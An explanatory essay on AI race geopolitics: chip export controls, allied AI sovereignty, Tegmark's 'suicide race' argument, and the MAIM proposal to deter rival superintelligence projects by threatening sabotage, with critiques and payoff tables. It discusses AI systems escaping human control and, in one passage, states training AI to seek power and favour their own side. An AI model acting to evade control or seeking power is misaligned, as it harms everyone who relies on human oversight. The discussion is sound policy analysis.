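Export controls may help China build the industry they are meant to hold back. Suppose China can import 100 units of AI chips a year and makes 20 of its own, and domestic output stays flat because customers prefer the imports. If an export ban on chips sends those customers to Chinese manufacturers, domestic output might double every year. If the ban also covers chipmaking equipment, output might grow by only 50% a year. The table shows how many units China would have acquired in total.

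| End of year | No ban | Ban on chips | Ban on chips and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 360 | 140 | 95 |
| 5 | 600 | 620 | 264 |
| 8 | 960 | 5,100 | 985 |

In this example, a ban on chips alone backfires in the fifth year, and the broader ban backfires in the eighth. Whether that matters depends on how soon somebody could build a superintelligence. Supporters of the controls who expect it within a few years can accept a stronger Chinese industry later. They can also reply that China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and that much of this growth would therefore have happened without the controls.

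Selling H200s has the opposite effects. It takes customers away from Huawei, but gives Chinese developers more compute now.

Another objection is that a permanent ban gives China no reason to cooperate. The threat of losing chips may persuade a country that still has them, but a country that has already lost them needs a way to get them back. The United States does not seem to have offered to lift its controls in return for Chinese safety rules, so the bargaining part of the plan is missing. The fur seal treaty, by contrast, paired its import ban with a reward for joining.

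The proposals differ in what they would ask of China. Trager and colleagues would judge China on how well it regulates AI, regardless of its political system. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join, but thinks Chips for Peace would be seriously weaker if China made its own chips and remained outside. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression, which China's leaders might regard as a demand to change how they govern. His 2024 version also expected adversaries to stop competing with democracies.

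Rivals can cooperate while competing. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing to sell nuclear technology to developing countries. But they agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so the example gives little support to the idea that a large American lead would make China more willing to sign an agreement.

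### Allies with plans of their own

Allies may also hesitate to depend on Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that when the US government blocked foreigners from Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, the company couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the block on the more specialised model, and international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July.

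A government that has lost access once has a reason to fund its own frontier developer. If several do so, the coalition will contain more racing teams, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually make a race more dangerous. CNAS wants the United States to reduce allies' demand for their own developers by offering them useful AI applications. It also supports secure data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute.

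O'Keefe proposes adding procedures to restrain the coalition's most powerful members. The United States would have to accept them, but it has been urging other governments not to create new international bodies for AI. Common standards could also limit the race between American companies, which a chip ban against China does not affect.

A coalition built on chips and money may also include countries that are not democracies. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Qatar, a monarchy, and Israel joined an American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The magazine Current Affairs criticises Amodei for dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. Admitting autocracies would bring more of the world under common safety rules, but it would weaken Amodei's argument that the coalition protects people from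 repression.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

The physicist Max Tegmark disputes the premise of the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West races to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so whichever side built it first would lose control of it, and both sides would lose. He calls this a "suicide race" to distinguish it from an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

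The value of a lead depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Suppose chip controls raise the coalition's chance of finishing first from 50% to 90%. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control, the controls lower the chance of a world under authoritarian AI from 45% to 9%. If the chance of losing control is 80%, they lower it only from 10% to 2%, and the 80% chance of losing control remains. An ally who fears permanent dictatorship more than loss of control may thus support the entente for the same reason Tegmark opposes it, which is to avoid the outcome each fears most.

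Tegmark instead proposes that each country develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Governments would ban AGI until its developers could offer numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other at first, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

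One reader of Tegmark's essay objected that defining tool AI as controllable AI merely restates the problem, since nobody has shown how to guarantee control. Another pointed out that a controllable assistant could still help somebody build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark replied that the standards would have to forbid unrestricted assistants too. His plan also assumes that both governments already see AGI as he does. A government that thinks it can control AGI will continue developing it out of self-interest.

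Defenders of the entente can answer that a long lead gives the coalition time to be careful. This argument works only if the coalition's companies use the time for safety rather than for racing one another. Amodei's June 2026 plan would have required them to test their models, but not yet to slow down.

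## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

As a coalition's lead grew, its rivals would have more reason to sabotage its AI projects before those projects succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think that fear of sabotage could keep every state from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attacker would be destroyed in return.

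A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to disable such a project rather than wait, so a state that foresees this has little to gain by starting one. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and consider it the default because it needs no treaty, only a shared understanding that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. They doubt that a voluntary halt would work, since armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

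"Superintelligence Strategy" treats AI research that runs without people as the most important thing to deter. Its example is an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a human and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

### From spying to strikes

| Step | What the threatened state does | What the target notices |
|---|---|---|
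| **Spying** | Finds out what the rival is building | Nothing, if it works |
| **Covert sabotage** | Secretly damages the project | Faults that may look like ordinary errors |
| **Open cyberattack** | Disrupts data centres or their power supply | An obvious attack |
| **Physical strikes** | Destroys data centres or power plants | An act of war |
| **Wider hostilities** | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A broader conflict |

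Starting with the milder steps gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think defending a project would be very hard, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

Several proposed rules are meant to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance what steps they would take, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The agreement not to fortify resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Inspectors would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. The standoff is meant to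 give states time to set up these inspections, not to last for decades.

### Four conditions for deterrence

A month after the proposal appeared, Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can see it** | They can detect missiles in flight | They can see large data centres, but not easily what the AI can do |
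| **They agree on the line** | A nuclear strike is unmistakable | AI improves gradually |
| **They can respond in time** | Enough weapons survive to strike back | They must act before the project succeeds, and may only delay it |
| **The threat is believable** | A country that has just been attacked has every reason to retaliate | A state would have to attack a nuclear power that hasn't attacked it |

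Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with MAD is partly unfair. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state using MAIM threatens to stop a rival's project before it is finished. It therefore doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and its sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody proves who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about this, but all four conditions in the table still apply.

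On the first condition, spies could probably learn a good deal, since security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. But a spy who learns about a model may not know how dangerous it is. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers can't predict a new model's abilities well, and they often improve it considerably after the main training.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on espionage first and add inspections later. That works only if spies can learn enough to make the first threat credible.

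The second condition is harder to meet. If the line is fully automated research, a state can approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents were already doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and no higher number would obviously justify an attack. MIRI adds that some people expect the last stage to take days or weeks, which would leave rivals little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have that stage lasting months to years.

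They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But whoever attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, while a company that trains a slightly better model may not think it has done anything hostile. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

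### How reliable the sabotage must be

Sabotage may only slow a rival's AI project, not stop it in time. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in two series of war games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them.

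Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, identify a related weakness. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is much the same as what it would lose to sabotage, so it may ignore the threat and risk sabotage.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and its project costs 10. If sabotage would destroy only the project, the state gains by racing unless sabotage is at least 90% likely to succeed. If the attacker would also do 90 worth of damage elsewhere whenever it stopped the project, about a 47% chance of success would be enough to deter the state. An attacker whose sabotage is unreliable therefore has a reason to make broader threats, which are more likely to start a war.

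Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state might avoid the most dangerous kinds of research, or spend money on defences that it would otherwise have spent on AI. A delay can also be enough if the leader isn't far ahead. By Lifland's estimate the United States leads China by four to eight months, so a six-month delay to the American project could erase most or all of that lead if China's own project escaped sabotage.

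### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat would be credible, mainly because fear of retaliation could deter the sabotage. They cite the American policy that a serious cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as an example of successful deterrence. That policy gives China good reason not to launch such an attack against an American AI project, and the United States could strengthen China's fear by promising massive retaliation. Governments also regard training AI as normal and bombing another country's data centres as outrageous.

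Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as governments understand the danger. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the threat has to be believable before anyone builds superintelligence, and nobody knows whether attitudes will change that quickly.

In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough odds on the main steps, taking the United States as the leader:

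1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
3. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. These are one person's guesses, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. Still, they suggest that MAIM could plausibly slow the race, and that attempts to enforce it could go wrong almost as often.

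### War before anyone has won

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races might lose, start a war or help create an AI that nobody can control. A government's belief that its rival is about to build a superintelligence could be enough to lead to war, even if nobody succeeds in building one.

States have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would become too strong. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why governments might also hold back from attacking a rival's AI project. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, and both leading states have nuclear weapons.

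But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and a crisis over the island and its chip factories could more easily turn into a war if either side also feared losing the AI race.

Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might enter a crisis believing it would win. MAIM relies on milder steps such as covert sabotage to avoid war, but these could contribute to war because a government might overestimate its strength if it didn't know that a rival had already damaged its systems.

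Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to attack each other's projects, but also less reason to make the threats that MAIM depends on. Deterrence works only if governments take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten an attack, but not so seriously that they attack at the first alarming report.

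Mueller and Mazarr, who wrote the RAND commentary with a third author, have also proposed reducing the danger by making countries harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more resilient AI industry that could keep advancing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. MAIM requires nearly the opposite of resilience, because the threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain easy to damage.

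### Why deterrence can't replace cooperation

*Against racing to AGI*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote a year before the paper on the triple risk, includes deterrence in a broader case against racing. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, then change its payoffs one step at a time. The table gives the payoffs for one country.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
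|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Racing makes catastrophe more likely** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **The winner may not be able to dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation and deterrence are possible** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Deterrence also supports the third step. If rivals can steal or sabotage the leader's AI, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate them, so it has less to gain from racing alone.

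Only the order of the numbers matters, because they rank outcomes by a country's preference. After the third step, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it would still race if it had even the slightest doubt about that rival, because racing is better if the rival races too. Only the last step makes holding back clearly worthwhile, by turning the game into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base that step on both cooperation and deterrence, but are much more confident in cooperation.

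Deterrence would probably be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, which are the easiest targets. AI may also strengthen cyber defences. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken report about a secret project could lead to a nuclear war.

Deterrence might also make AI more likely to seek power, because a state would want to police its rivals with systems trained to strongly favour its own side and prevail against an opponent. States might train such systems without MAIM too, however, and a delay from deterrence would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence would reduce the danger overall, so they don't firmly recommend it.

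Rendall and colleagues suggest that rival states could share what they learn about alignment without needing a treaty. Each has a reason to do so, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would help even if the two countries kept racing, and might signal that they would prefer to stop.

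### Would threats help or hinder an agreement?

A treaty needs some penalty for violations, and sabotage could be one. MIRI's draft treaty lets the United States and China each block inspections of its own projects, so sabotage might be the only penalty left if one of them cheated. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

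The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* can show how threats and cooperation might work together. Suppose cooperation by itself raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2.

| What is in place | Least chance that the rival holds back for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| **Neither** | 100% |
| **Threats only** | 50% |
| **Cooperation only** | 33% |
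| **Both** | 25% |

Threats therefore help when a country trusts its rival slightly too little to hold back without them. But they can also reduce trust. A country that saw a 40% chance of its rival showing restraint would hold back without any threats. If threats lowered its estimate to 20%, it would race, even though they had also made racing less attractive.

Threats could also make inspections harder to arrange, because declaring data centres would give rivals a list of targets. If a government hid or fortified its data centres instead, inspectors would find it harder to learn what they were for. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep watching. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal dangerous models, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

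Penalties such as joint off-switches would avoid part of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues mention these switches, and the AI Futures Project's plan has a similar feature. If both countries installed such switches under an agreement, each could stop the other's project without firing a missile, although a secret data centre would not have one.

Threats of sabotage are probably most useful once an agreement has set limits that inspectors can check, because a state can then avoid an attack by complying. Without such limits, a state can't be sure what would provoke an attack, and may decide it is safest to hide its project and finish it sooner.
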